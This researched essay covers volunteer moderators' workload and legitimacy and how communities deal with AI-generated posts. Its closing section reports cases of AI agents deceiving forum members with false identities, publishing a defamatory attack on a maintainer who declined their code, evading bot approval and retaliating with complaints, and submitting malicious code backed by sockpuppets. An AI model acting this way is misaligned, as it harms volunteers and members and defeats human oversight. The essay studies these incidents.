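Platform records show that a moderator removed a post, but researchers usually have to ask people to learn how long the moderator hesitated and whether other members thought the decision was fair. The answers matter for overseeing AI agents because volunteers do much of the work of judging suspicious accounts, and members are subject to the rules.

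### Three groups that moderators answer to

On 2 July 2015, volunteer moderators disabled more than 2,200 subreddits to protest against Reddit's poor tools and support. The company was losing advertising revenue and gave in to their demands within hours. Within two months it had hired its first chief technical officer, partly to improve its moderation software.

Matias (2016) studied the protest in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, using 14 interviews with moderators and hundreds of public statements and discussions. Scholars had tended to describe moderation as unpaid work for a company, service to a community, or rule by a small group that chooses its own successors. Matias argues that moderators have to satisfy the company, their community and their fellow moderators, often all at once. He calls this "civic labor" and kept the term in the later journal version, *The Civic Labor of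 Volunteer Moderators Online* (Matias, 2019).

The protest against Reddit put these groups in conflict. Some communities censured or ejected moderators who had joined on the community's behalf without asking members. Others held votes or sent many private messages to push reluctant moderators into joining.

Moderators also differed in how they justified their power. Some called themselves dictators and told people who disliked their decisions to stay away. Others said they were janitors who merely cleaned up. They used the word "janitor" to answer accusations of censorship, and told Matias it was not a complaint about working for Reddit without pay. Some communities also published reports on how many posts their moderators had removed and why.

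Visible removals attract such accusations. In *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, Gilbert (2020) studied r/AskHistorians, where moderators delete answers that fall short of academic standards. In April 2017 someone asked there about old photographs of a sex show performed for men in uniform. Moderators let the question stay, and it received 15,023 upvotes. Readers said they had learned from the answer, but the moderators who had to keep the discussion civil received abusive messages.

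### How much time moderators give

To quantify this work, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) collected private moderation logs from 126 subreddits for *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*. The logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people. Each entry records when a moderator finished an action, such as removing a comment, but not when they started.

The researchers estimated how long each action took from the time since the moderator's previous action. Suppose a moderator removes comments at 10:00:00, 10:00:20, 10:00:50 and 10:06:00. The second removal counts as 20 seconds and the third as 30. The fourth comes more than a minute after the third, so it counts as the start of a new session. For the first and fourth removals, the researchers would use that moderator's median time for the same kind of action.

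From these durations and public data on moderators' activity, they estimated that Reddit's 21,522 active moderators together spent at least 466 hours a day on moderation in 2020. A second method gave 359 to 611 hours. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American content moderators advertised on the freelance site Upwork, the work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. Other hourly rates put the value between $1 million and $4.4 million.

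The busiest tenth of moderators in the logs each spent between 3 and 40 minutes a day on recorded actions and accounted for 68% of the total, while the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day. If one of the busiest moderators leaves, a subreddit may lose most of its capacity to deal with a sudden increase in posts.

The estimate is a minimum, and probably a very low one. It works out at about 78 seconds a day for each active moderator, or nine minutes a week, while many moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey reported at least an hour a week. Keen moderators may have been more likely to answer that survey, and people may overestimate their own hours. But the logs also leave out answering messages, debating decisions with other moderators and building tools. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), which uses the same logs, found that counting only publicly visible work drastically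 underestimates the labour in a subreddit. Even the private logs don't directly record time spent thinking, so a moderator who studies a suspicious post for six minutes may be credited with 20 seconds.

That gap matters because AI agents can produce many posts that take a long time to judge. If agents added 10,000 doubtful posts a day across Reddit, and each took a moderator two minutes to assess, moderation would take 333 more hours a day, an increase of about 70% on the 2020 estimate. Volunteers may not have the time. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, cites earlier research in which moderators worked with little support from the platform, and many burned out or left.

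### Why some communities restrict AI-generated content

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how moderators handle AI-generated posts. It is based on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers.

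The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI, so the interviews can't show how common such concerns were. A search of subreddits' written rules gives a better idea. About 4% had a rule on AI, but the figure was 20% among the largest 1%.

Nine of the moderators objected to the quality of AI-generated posts. On r/AskHistorians, AI-written answers looked well researched but contained errors and invented citations. A moderator there worried that convincing mistakes would undermine readers' trust in the whole forum.

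Ten moderators were concerned about **relationships between members**. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects simply, said its purpose was for people to write in their own words, so even a correct AI answer would miss the point. The same was true of r/WritingPrompts, where members practise writing stories. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView asked how anyone could change a poster's view if ChatGPT had written it.

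Eight moderators had seen **malicious uses** that made their job harder. Bots using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, and its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff for help. On r/news, someone tried to sway opinion with accounts that had first used automated comments to collect karma, the points that Reddit users earn from votes. Some subreddits let only accounts with enough karma post, a rule meant to keep bad actors out, but automation had made karma easy to collect.

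Better language models weaken the first objection, as Lloyd and colleagues expected. They don't affect the second, because an agent that wrote excellent stories for r/WritingPrompts would still take readers' attention from members who were there to practise. They strengthen the third, since a more convincing fake account is harder to catch.

Some moderators accepted AI as a tool if the ideas were the poster's own. A moderator of r/AskHistorians gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. Three moderators said AI could help people who aren't fluent in English. In contrast, r/WritingPrompts banned all use of AI, so its moderators didn't have to decide how much help was too much.

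### Signs of AI writing and the fear of a false accusation

The moderators had few reliable ways to enforce these rules. Twelve looked for patterns in the text or image, such as an answer that keeps repeating its main point. Six checked the account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Four relied on knowing how people in their community usually write, and four on knowing the subject. For example, a moderator of r/museum would question a post about a 16th-century French academic painter nobody had heard of.

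Six moderators had pasted posts into AI-detection software, although they knew it made mistakes. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said that one detector flagged every poem as AI-generated. The subreddit tested a bot that would have run a detector on every new post, but never adopted it.

Checking an AI-generated answer takes much longer than posting one. The answers were often long, and moderators had to read them in full to find the errors. Moderators were also careful because a false accusation can drive away an honest member. On r/explainlikeimfive, they might watch an account for a while before banning it. On r/ChangeMyView, they used several checks and always tried to talk to the suspected user.

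Several moderators relied on members to report suspicious posts. This spread the work, but moderators then had to deal with members' accusations as well as the posts. A moderator of a political subreddit said that members were accusing each other of posting AI-written comments, which the moderator considered a form of incivility.

Most of the 15 moderators were confident that their methods worked, but the interviews didn't test whether they were right. A moderator who removes a post seldom finds out for certain whether AI wrote it. Someone who used AI has a reason to deny it, and an innocent person will deny it too, so a denial doesn't show whether the moderator was right. Lloyd and colleagues cite experiments in which people couldn't reliably tell AI writing from human writing, and a study in which detectors were biased against non-native English writers. A moderator could therefore repeatedly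 accuse the same kinds of people wrongly without noticing.

Seven moderators thought AI-generated posts had become less common after they introduced rules. People may have stopped using AI or become better at hiding it, and moderators would see fewer obvious cases either way. r/CryptoCurrency first allowed AI if people disclosed it, but many didn't disclose it, quality fell, and members voted for a ban.

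These moderators dealt mainly with people who pasted in text from ChatGPT and with fairly simple bots. One said, "Bots obviously don't read rules." An agent can read them, though in Yang and colleagues' tests coding agents rarely looked for rules that their software didn't load. Talking to the suspected user is also a weaker check now. In 2023, a bot might have ignored a moderator's message or sent a nonsensical reply. An agent can apologise, defend its post or explain how it came to write it, which gives the moderator more text to read.

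### What server operators would let AI do

Moderators who distrust AI-generated posts may still want AI to help with their own work. For *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues held sessions of about two hours with 20 people who run or moderate independent social media servers, most of them on Mastodon. They showed participants sketches of possible AI tools and described situations such as an AI removing a long-standing member's post.

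The participants mostly wanted help gathering context. One asked to see the message that a reported post was replying to. Another wanted to know whether a user had been fighting with the same person for six months. An operator in Europe wanted an explanation of references to American politics that might make a post offensive. Several were tired of seeing the same spam repeatedly.

Most were much less willing to let AI make decisions. They wanted people to approve bans and deletions, and thought the administrator should answer for any mistake. One said a system should never delete a post the moderator couldn't restore. Several worried that a general-purpose model would punish members for language they used among themselves. Nine of the 20 worked on servers for LGBTQ+ people, who may use reclaimed slurs as friendly terms.

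But some operators made exceptions where the work was traumatic or dull. One operator's server already automatically deleted images that software flagged as possible child sexual abuse, and the operator accepted that some deletions would be wrong. Another wanted software to delete accounts that showed several signs of spam at once. The operators were weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of waiting for a volunteer, who might be asleep for the next eight hours.

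Many operators also wanted to consult members before introducing AI. Their suggestions included an announcement, a vote, letting each user opt in, and giving people time to move to another server. Most of the operators hadn't used these tools, and only a trial could establish whether they would keep to the limits they said they wanted. Someone who insists on approving every deletion may stop checking them after a month of correct suggestions, or may turn the tool off after one bad mistake.

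### Accepting an authority and deserving acceptance

The operators asked for what would make members accept AI in moderation: notice, explanations and a way to reverse mistakes. Researchers call such acceptance perceived legitimacy. Whether an authority deserves to be accepted is a separate question, and the answer depends on a standard such as democracy or respect for rights.

Surveys can measure whether members accept a moderator, but not whether they should. Members might be happy with a friendly moderator who secretly takes money from advertisers, or reject a careful one who enforces a reasonable rule against a popular member.

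Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, has studied why people accept decisions by courts and the police. According to his theory of procedural justice, people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether they win. They are more likely to accept the decision if they had a chance to speak and the authority treated them with respect and seemed neutral and well-intentioned. They are then more likely to obey and cooperate, even when nobody is watching. This would be especially useful to volunteer moderators, who can't check everything.

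*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) points out that Tyler also found that many people judge a decision's legitimacy largely by whether it gives them what they wanted. If that is true online, better procedures can persuade only some of the people who lose that the decision was legitimate.

Past goodwill may help an institution get through an unpopular decision. The political scientist James Gibson has studied this kind of support for the US Supreme Court. After the court settled the disputed presidential election of 2000, the losing side complied quickly and the court's standing didn't measurably fall. A new AI moderator would have none of the goodwill that a moderation team might have built up over ten years.

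### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Pan and colleagues tested how much the decision-maker matters. They recruited American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept 93 valid responses. Each participant saw four moderation decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users.

The researchers invented each decision by randomly choosing one of nine real posts and whether Facebook had supposedly removed it. People in an earlier survey had strongly disagreed about these posts. Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and rated the decision-maker on five statements, such as that it could be trusted and that Facebook should keep using it. The lowest and highest possible totals were 20 points apart.

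Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The other differences were too small to be sure of. The researchers had expected juries to score highest because they are more democratic. Many participants worried that Facebook wouldn't vet jurors or that jurors would apply their own beliefs.

Whether participants agreed with the decision had a much larger effect. Those who agreed completely rated the decision-maker about 7.4 points higher than those who disagreed completely. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel therefore raised acceptance about as much as a one-step increase in agreement on the five-point scale.

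At the end, participants compared the four directly. Some named more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but about a third trusted it least. Those who distrusted it often said that it lacked human understanding or performed badly, so impartiality alone was not enough to earn trust. Language models handle context better than the software these participants probably had in mind, so opinions of algorithms may have changed since the survey.

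The experiment has other limits. Nobody had a post of their own removed, and participants read only a short description of each process. Pan and colleagues chose divisive posts, so participants' agreement with a decision could matter more than it would have with obvious spam. The study also left out volunteer moderators, because communities have their own norms and the same people often write and enforce the rules. A subreddit's moderator is a fellow user, like a juror, but may have years of experience, like an expert, so the ranking doesn't show where members would place volunteer moderators.

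Earlier research by Fan and Zhang found that users thought juries' decisions were fairer than an algorithm's. Their participants used working jury systems, while Pan and colleagues' participants only read about a jury. Taking part may increase people's trust in a jury, which would be a reason for a community to try one before rejecting the idea.

### Members who support the rules but not the decisions

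People in a community may like a rule but dislike how moderators apply it. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, measured both attitudes. They sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented in the subreddit in spring 2022 and received 798 complete responses.

Each person read five real comments that someone had reported for breaking a rule. For each comment, they said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the moderators would do. They saw the subreddit's rules only afterwards, mixed with decoys from other subreddits, and said how much they supported the real ones.

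For four of the five rules, more than 70% of participants rated their support at least four out of five. But their opinions on individual comments correlated only weakly with the moderators' decisions. The correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.45 depending on the rule, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match. Even at 0.45, participants' opinions would account for only about a fifth of the variation in moderators' decisions.

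Participants weren't much better at predicting what moderators would do, and they underestimated how many comments moderators removed. Many didn't know what the moderators' approach was, so the disagreement didn't come only from people who understood it and objected to it.

These figures probably exaggerate the conflict in the subreddit as a whole. The researchers used only reported comments, which are more controversial than most. Fewer than one in ten people who received the link completed the survey, and those who did had older accounts and fewer removed comments than the average commenter. Adjusting for such differences left the main results unchanged, but it can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure.

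Koshy and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Jhaver and others of Reddit users who had recently had a post removed. About 60% thought the removal was unfair, and 73% said they hadn't expected it, although nearly half said they had read the rules. Users who knew the rules were more likely to consider the removal fair. That fits the theory of procedural justice, but users who already respect a community may also be more likely to read its rules.

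A rule about AI could produce the same split. Members may agree to ban "AI-generated posts" and then disagree about whether the ban covers a translated answer or a paragraph that ChatGPT tidied up. A community could find these disagreements by asking members to judge ten real examples before it votes on the wording.

On the same subreddit, Srinivasan and colleagues found that people broke fewer rules immediately after moderators removed one of their comments. Together, the two studies suggest that people may follow a rule while disliking how moderators apply it. But the studies cover different years and different people, so they can't show that the users who broke fewer rules were the ones who disagreed with the moderators.

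Someone may tell a researcher that a ban on AI is fair and still use ChatGPT when short of time. People also have reasons to give answers that make them look good, especially about breaking rules. Interviews can show why a moderator waited before banning an account, a reason that logs don't record. To learn whether members follow a rule, researchers need to compare what they say with what they later post.

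### The Stack Exchange strike

In 2023, Stack Exchange and its volunteer moderators had a dispute about AI. The company runs question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Members elect many of the moderators. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had banned AI-generated answers. Moderators enforced the ban by removing large numbers of posts and suspending people who kept submitting AI-generated answers.

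At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators to stop nearly all removals and suspensions based on suspected AI use. It said that detection tools often made mistakes and that moderators were punishing innocent people. Moderators replied that the company hadn't consulted them, and that its private instructions were stricter than the version it had published. Many of them went on strike on 5 June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides negotiated and agreed on kinds of evidence that moderators could use.

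The company had a serious point about false positives. Lloyd and colleagues' interviews from the same summer show how uncertain detection was, even when moderators took care. But the company also overruled the moderators, who had to clean up the posts, without giving them a say. It was trying to protect accused users from an unfair process, but its moderators considered its own process unfair, which also matters for procedural justice.

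It is also unclear whether the original ban served the sites well. The people who enforce a rule can firmly support it without seeing the harm it does. Lloyd and colleagues cite one study which found that banning AI on Stack Exchange reduced the number and quality of questions and answers. They cite others which found that the arrival of ChatGPT reduced visits and questions, because people could get simple answers elsewhere.

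Like the Reddit protest in 2015, the strike shows that it matters whether moderators accept the rules, as well as whether members do. A platform can change its policy on AI agents in a day, but it needs volunteers to carry the policy out, and they can stop working if they think the policy makes their community worse.

### Whose acceptance matters when an agent breaks a rule

Procedural justice is a theory about people, and there is little reason to apply it to an agent. An agent may respond to a patient moderator with a polite promise to do better, but the promise is no evidence that it will. A short correction would work as well as a long, sympathetic one and take less of a volunteer's time.

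Whether operators accept a rule can matter a great deal, because moderators are poor at detecting AI-written posts. Suppose operators would submit 100 undisclosed AI-written posts a week to a forum that bans them, and moderators can spot one in five. Enforcement alone would remove 20. If half of the operators think the ban is fair and obey it, 50 posts are never submitted and moderators catch 10 of the rest, so the forum avoids 60 posts with half as many removals. Giving operators a fair hearing could therefore be worthwhile, even if it takes time.

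But some operators will never accept the rule. Someone who uses agents to promote a cryptocurrency profits from looking like an independent member, and explaining the community's values won't change that. Moderators can delete the posts without this operator's agreement.

Most of these rules protect the human members, who report suspicious posts and can leave if a forum fills with agents or if moderators keep accusing them of being agents. Their views may also change, so a vote held when agents were new may not show what members think two years later. On r/museum, members objected to AI-generated art, so moderators banned it for a while and then gradually allowed some. Other members then protested against the change.

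Moderators also have to choose a procedure before they know whether a suspicious account belongs to a person. If they ban suspected agents without a hearing, they will mistakenly ban some people, such as poets whose work a detector misclassified or newcomers writing in a second language. They could instead hide a doubtful post, give the account holder one chance to reply, and have a second moderator check the case before any ban. Some agents would reply too, but the one-reply limit would keep them from turning every case into a long argument.

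## Reported cases of AI agents breaking community rules

Volunteers have already dealt with AI accounts that broke their communities' rules. Four well-documented cases took place between late 2024 and July 2026. None of the operators had asked the community for permission.

### A secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its members or moderators. The subreddit's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers wanted to test how well language models persuade people who have asked for arguments against their own views.

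*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that, for each discussion, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model chose the best, and software posted it after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users had agreed to take part.

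Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience, to give its argument more weight. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

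These accounts weren't fully AI agents, because the researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand. There is little doubt that people were responsible for the false claims, since they saw each one and didn't remove it.

The researchers disclosed 34 accounts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit removed 21 of them and missed or left the other 13, but it's unclear when Reddit removed the 21. The number of comments is also uncertain. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, put it at about 1,700 in an interview with the podcast Community Signal. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied has fewer comments but covers 33 accounts, so it may include comments that Reddit had hidden from members.

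The moderators knew nothing about the experiment until the researchers told them. MacGregor had recognised one of the accounts as a bot before he joined the team, but he took it for part of a foreign disinformation campaign and didn't report it. A report might not have helped, because the moderators already had a backlog and the subreddit received tens of thousands of comments a day, only about 14 of them from the experiment.

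On 17 March 2025, the researchers wrote to the moderators, apologising for breaking the rule but arguing that the subject was important enough to justify it. MacGregor says they then answered questions openly, listed the accounts and shared their ethics documents. The moderators spent about a week agreeing on a response and complained to the university's ethics commission. MacGregor most wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, because he feared that a journal article would encourage other researchers to experiment on the community.

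The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the study was valuable and its risks were minimal. The risk it considered was that a comment would traumatise someone. The moderators were also defending members' confidence that they were arguing with people, which a comment can weaken across the subreddit even if it doesn't harm its reader.

The moderators told their members on 26 April, 40 days after finding out, and the publicity brought results that the private complaint had not. Within days, Reddit had banned the accounts and announced that it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would consult communities before future experiments on them. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based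 study* adds that the researchers apologised and stopped using the data.

The ethics committee could have prevented the experiment if its advice had been binding. It had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible. Alpert and Adams point out that the experiment didn't control for other bots, so some of the users its bots persuaded may also have been AI.

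### MJ Rathbun and the volunteer who declined its code

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent submitted it on GitHub, where programmers share code and review each other's changes. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, declined the submission.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also spent longer writing up the task than the change would have taken him, because he wanted to help beginners join the project, and an agent that might soon be gone couldn't benefit from that. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

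The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post ran to about 1,100 words, and Shambaugh says the agent's writing included obvious inventions. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute and later admitted that its article included quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

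The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, and to keep a blog so that they could follow its work without getting messages from it. The agent published the attack on that blog.

The operator says they rarely wrote more than ten words at a time to the agent, and that when it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They say they did not order the attack or read it beforehand, and that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they only told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, but the operator never explained why they kept the agent running for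 six more days.

They also published the agent's persona file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to push back and not let anyone intimidate it. The only limits in the file were not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

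### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

Much of his evidence counts against the last possibility. The code, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced its long posts too quickly for someone working by hand. The posts also read like AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different style.

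The operator could still have sent a one-line instruction at any time during those 59 hours. The evidence separating the first two possibilities is weaker. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. The attack also stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was paying attention. But the operator is anonymous, has reasons to play down their part, and may have invented the persona file. The only available record of the agent's activity is on GitHub. The 75% is therefore a judgement by the person who was attacked, though he also sets out the evidence against it.

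Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have written a combative persona for it. Or the agent may have added some of the lines in the persona file itself, since the file included an invitation to edit it. The operator couldn't say when the instruction not to stand down had appeared.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to future victims whether an agent or its operator starts an attack, because attacks like this are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. The difference matters more for prevention, because requiring operators to approve every post would stop agents from attacking people on their own but wouldn't stop an operator who wanted an attack.

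Moderators don't have to establish who caused a problem before they act. The operator says they learned of the reaction to the attack and left the agent running. It is easier to establish what an operator did after hearing about a problem than who caused it, so a community could ask the operator to stop the agent and take down the post, and impose a penalty if the operator doesn't.

Matplotlib's code review kept the agent's change out of the library. But Shambaugh had no power over the agent's blog and no way to find its operator. The model providers weren't well placed to help either, because the operator had switched between several of them so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as evidence. The account has since been inactive.

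### TomWikiAssist's complaint against its moderators

A month later, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent soon admitted that it was built with Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, and posted a notice saying so on its user page. The fullest account is *TomWikiAssist*, published on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia.

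English Wikipedia requires approval for bots, and an administrator blocked an AI agent there as an unapproved bot. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later said it had skipped the approval process because the process was slow.

Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, the administrator asked on the agent's talk page what it had been trying to do. The agent answered at length and named its operator. After another editor tried to halt it, the agent posted a complaint that cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It couldn't use the noticeboard where editors report misconduct, so it asked someone uninvolved to file the complaint there. The agent then lost access to its talk page as well.

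Parts of this complaint would have deserved consideration if a person had made them. The agent alleged that the editor had called it a slur for robots and had pressed it to identify its operator. An insult to a program may hurt nobody, but the second allegation concerns the operator's privacy. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity. The Wikipedian asks whether anyone is responsible when an agent reveals one, and whether it matters if the agent gives the wrong name.

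Editors had twice tried to stop the agent by posting text intended to make its language model stop responding. According to The Wikipedian, the first attempt worked, but the second failed because the operator had since changed the agent's software. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) says the method didn't work at all. Either way, a block is more dependable because Wikipedia's servers enforce it however the agent is built. The attempts also became one of the agent's complaints.

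In *The Interrogation*, a 12 March post on its own blog, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) called the block fair but objected to the questions about who was in charge. The post didn't mention the conduct complaint.

Reports differ on how long the agent had been editing. In another passage quoted by Gizmodo, the agent said it had edited "for weeks", and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says the same. The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the first week of March, at most six days before volunteers flagged it. The agent also described its editing as "at scale", while The Wikipedian says it kept to the pace and volume of a human editor. Wikipedia's public record of edits is better evidence on both points than the agent's own account. The Wikipedian's dates are probably more reliable because its author worked from the talk pages.

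It's also hard to say how much the agent did on its own. The post says its operator set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and he didn't review its edits before they went live. The operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, broadly agreed when 404 Media interviewed him. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which relays the interview, says he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and stopped watching closely after the first few edits. But he also said he "might have suggested" it write about the episode, so the blog posts may have been something he asked for rather than the agent's spontaneous protest.

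Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that he later described the editors as "disoriented and terrified". He lost the account but shows little sign of accepting the community's right to decide.

In a discussion that began in February, one Wikipedia editor argued that it makes no practical difference whether an account belongs to an agent or to a person pretending to be one. That is true of the decision to block the account, since the editing broke the rules either way, but less so of the talk page, where volunteers spent time questioning an account that could answer at any length.

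On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and used residential proxies, which make an account appear to connect from ordinary homes. It stopped without arguing, and Wikipedia blocked it. Because it never explained itself, editors can only suspect that it was an agent. On 20 March, Wikipedia adopted a rule against AI-written article text, but Beutler Ink says TomWikiAssist wasn't the reason.

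### A safety test that reached a real project

The fourth case began in a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI stopped all tests within an hour of a security alert, found no resulting harm, and worked with GitHub to clean up and notify the people involved. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

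AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. AISI had transcripts of the tests, which are much better evidence than Shambaugh had, and says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a simulation, so even complete records may not show what an agent believed about its situation.

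The maintainer's review was the safeguard that worked, as it was at matplotlib. AISI acknowledges that several instances were close calls and depended on people being alert. The fake identities were sockpuppets, so a maintainer who sees several unfamiliar accounts urging the same change has reason to review it more slowly.

### Who could be reached, and who could stop the agent

| Case | Who volunteers could reach | Who stopped it | How long it took | Who bore the cost |
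|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | The researchers, after they came forward | The researchers, when the study ended | About four months | Members and moderators |
| MJ Rathbun | Only the agent, until the operator came forward | Probably the operator | At least six days after the attack | Shambaugh |
| TomWikiAssist | The agent | Wikipedia's administrators | Days, by The Wikipedian's dates | Volunteer editors |
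| AISI test | Only the agent's accounts, until AISI got in touch | AISI | Up to three days, then within an hour of the alert | The maintainer and others the agent contacted |

AISI acted fastest once it knew its agent was misbehaving, because it controlled the machines and had security staff watching them. By then, the agent had been misbehaving for up to three days. An operator running OpenClaw at home can also switch an agent off but may not have any alerts. MJ Rathbun's operator did get alerts from the agent itself and told it to deal with them.

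Wikipedia was the only community that could stop an agent without the operator's help. Its volunteers had a rule that clearly applied and the power to enforce it, so they didn't have to prove who was behind the account. But the block covered only Wikipedia, and the agent kept writing elsewhere.

On r/ChangeMyView, the moderators also had a clear rule against AI comments and the power to ban accounts, but they couldn't enforce the rule because they didn't know which accounts were breaking it. The rule still helped afterwards, because the researchers had to admit that they had broken it and couldn't present the experiment as ordinary participation.

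These incidents burdened the volunteers much more than the operators. The leader of the Zurich study received a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Jacobs lost a Wikipedia account. MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous and faced no reported penalty. Among the volunteers, Shambaugh wrote several long posts explaining what had happened, and the moderators of r/ChangeMyView went through several drafts of their complaint.

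### Retaliation against moderators

People have long retaliated against moderators, as the abusive messages to r/AskHistorians show. In three of these cases, an agent pressured a volunteer who had turned it down or stood in its way. MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Shambaugh's reputation, TomWikiAssist used Wikipedia's conduct rules against an editor, and the agent in AISI's test invented people to make a decision look unpopular.

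Like other posts by agents, these attacks take far longer to answer than to write. The target may also have nobody to appeal to, because the attack can appear on a site their community doesn't control.

Shambaugh's experience suggests one defence, which is to give a short public reason for each refusal. Readers tended to side with the agent when they came straight to its blog, but did so less often when they had read his account or the original GitHub discussion. People who follow a link to his blog may have been sympathetic already, so this is only weak evidence that the explanation changed their minds. But a short reason takes little effort to write, and it gives anyone who hears about the dispute later something to check.

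A community that hears appeals only from operators could also accept complaints about moderators only from operators, and pass them to a moderator who wasn't involved. Jacobs could then have objected to how editors tried to identify him, and they would have had one complaint from him to consider.

The volunteers didn't give way in any of the three cases. That is encouraging, but it may reflect which cases become known more than how volunteers usually respond. A maintainer who accepted an agent's code to avoid a public argument would have little reason to tell anyone.

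### What reported cases leave out

Most of these cases became known because the agent or the people behind it made them public. The Zurich researchers planned to publish, MJ Rathbun wrote its attack in public, and AISI reported its own failure. TomWikiAssist admitted what it was as soon as editors asked. According to ForkLog, the administrator who blocked it told 404 Media that the editors had been lucky, because other agents have a reason to hide. HermeneuticMind tried to hide its connection, but it drew attention by ignoring warnings.

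Case reports can't show how common rule-breaking agents are or how agents usually behave, because they cover only the agents that attract notice. Suppose 1,000 agents edit a site in a year, and 10 of them quarrel with moderators while the other 990 go unnoticed. News coverage would consist entirely of quarrels. It wouldn't show whether the other 990 were correcting spelling or inserting subtle errors.

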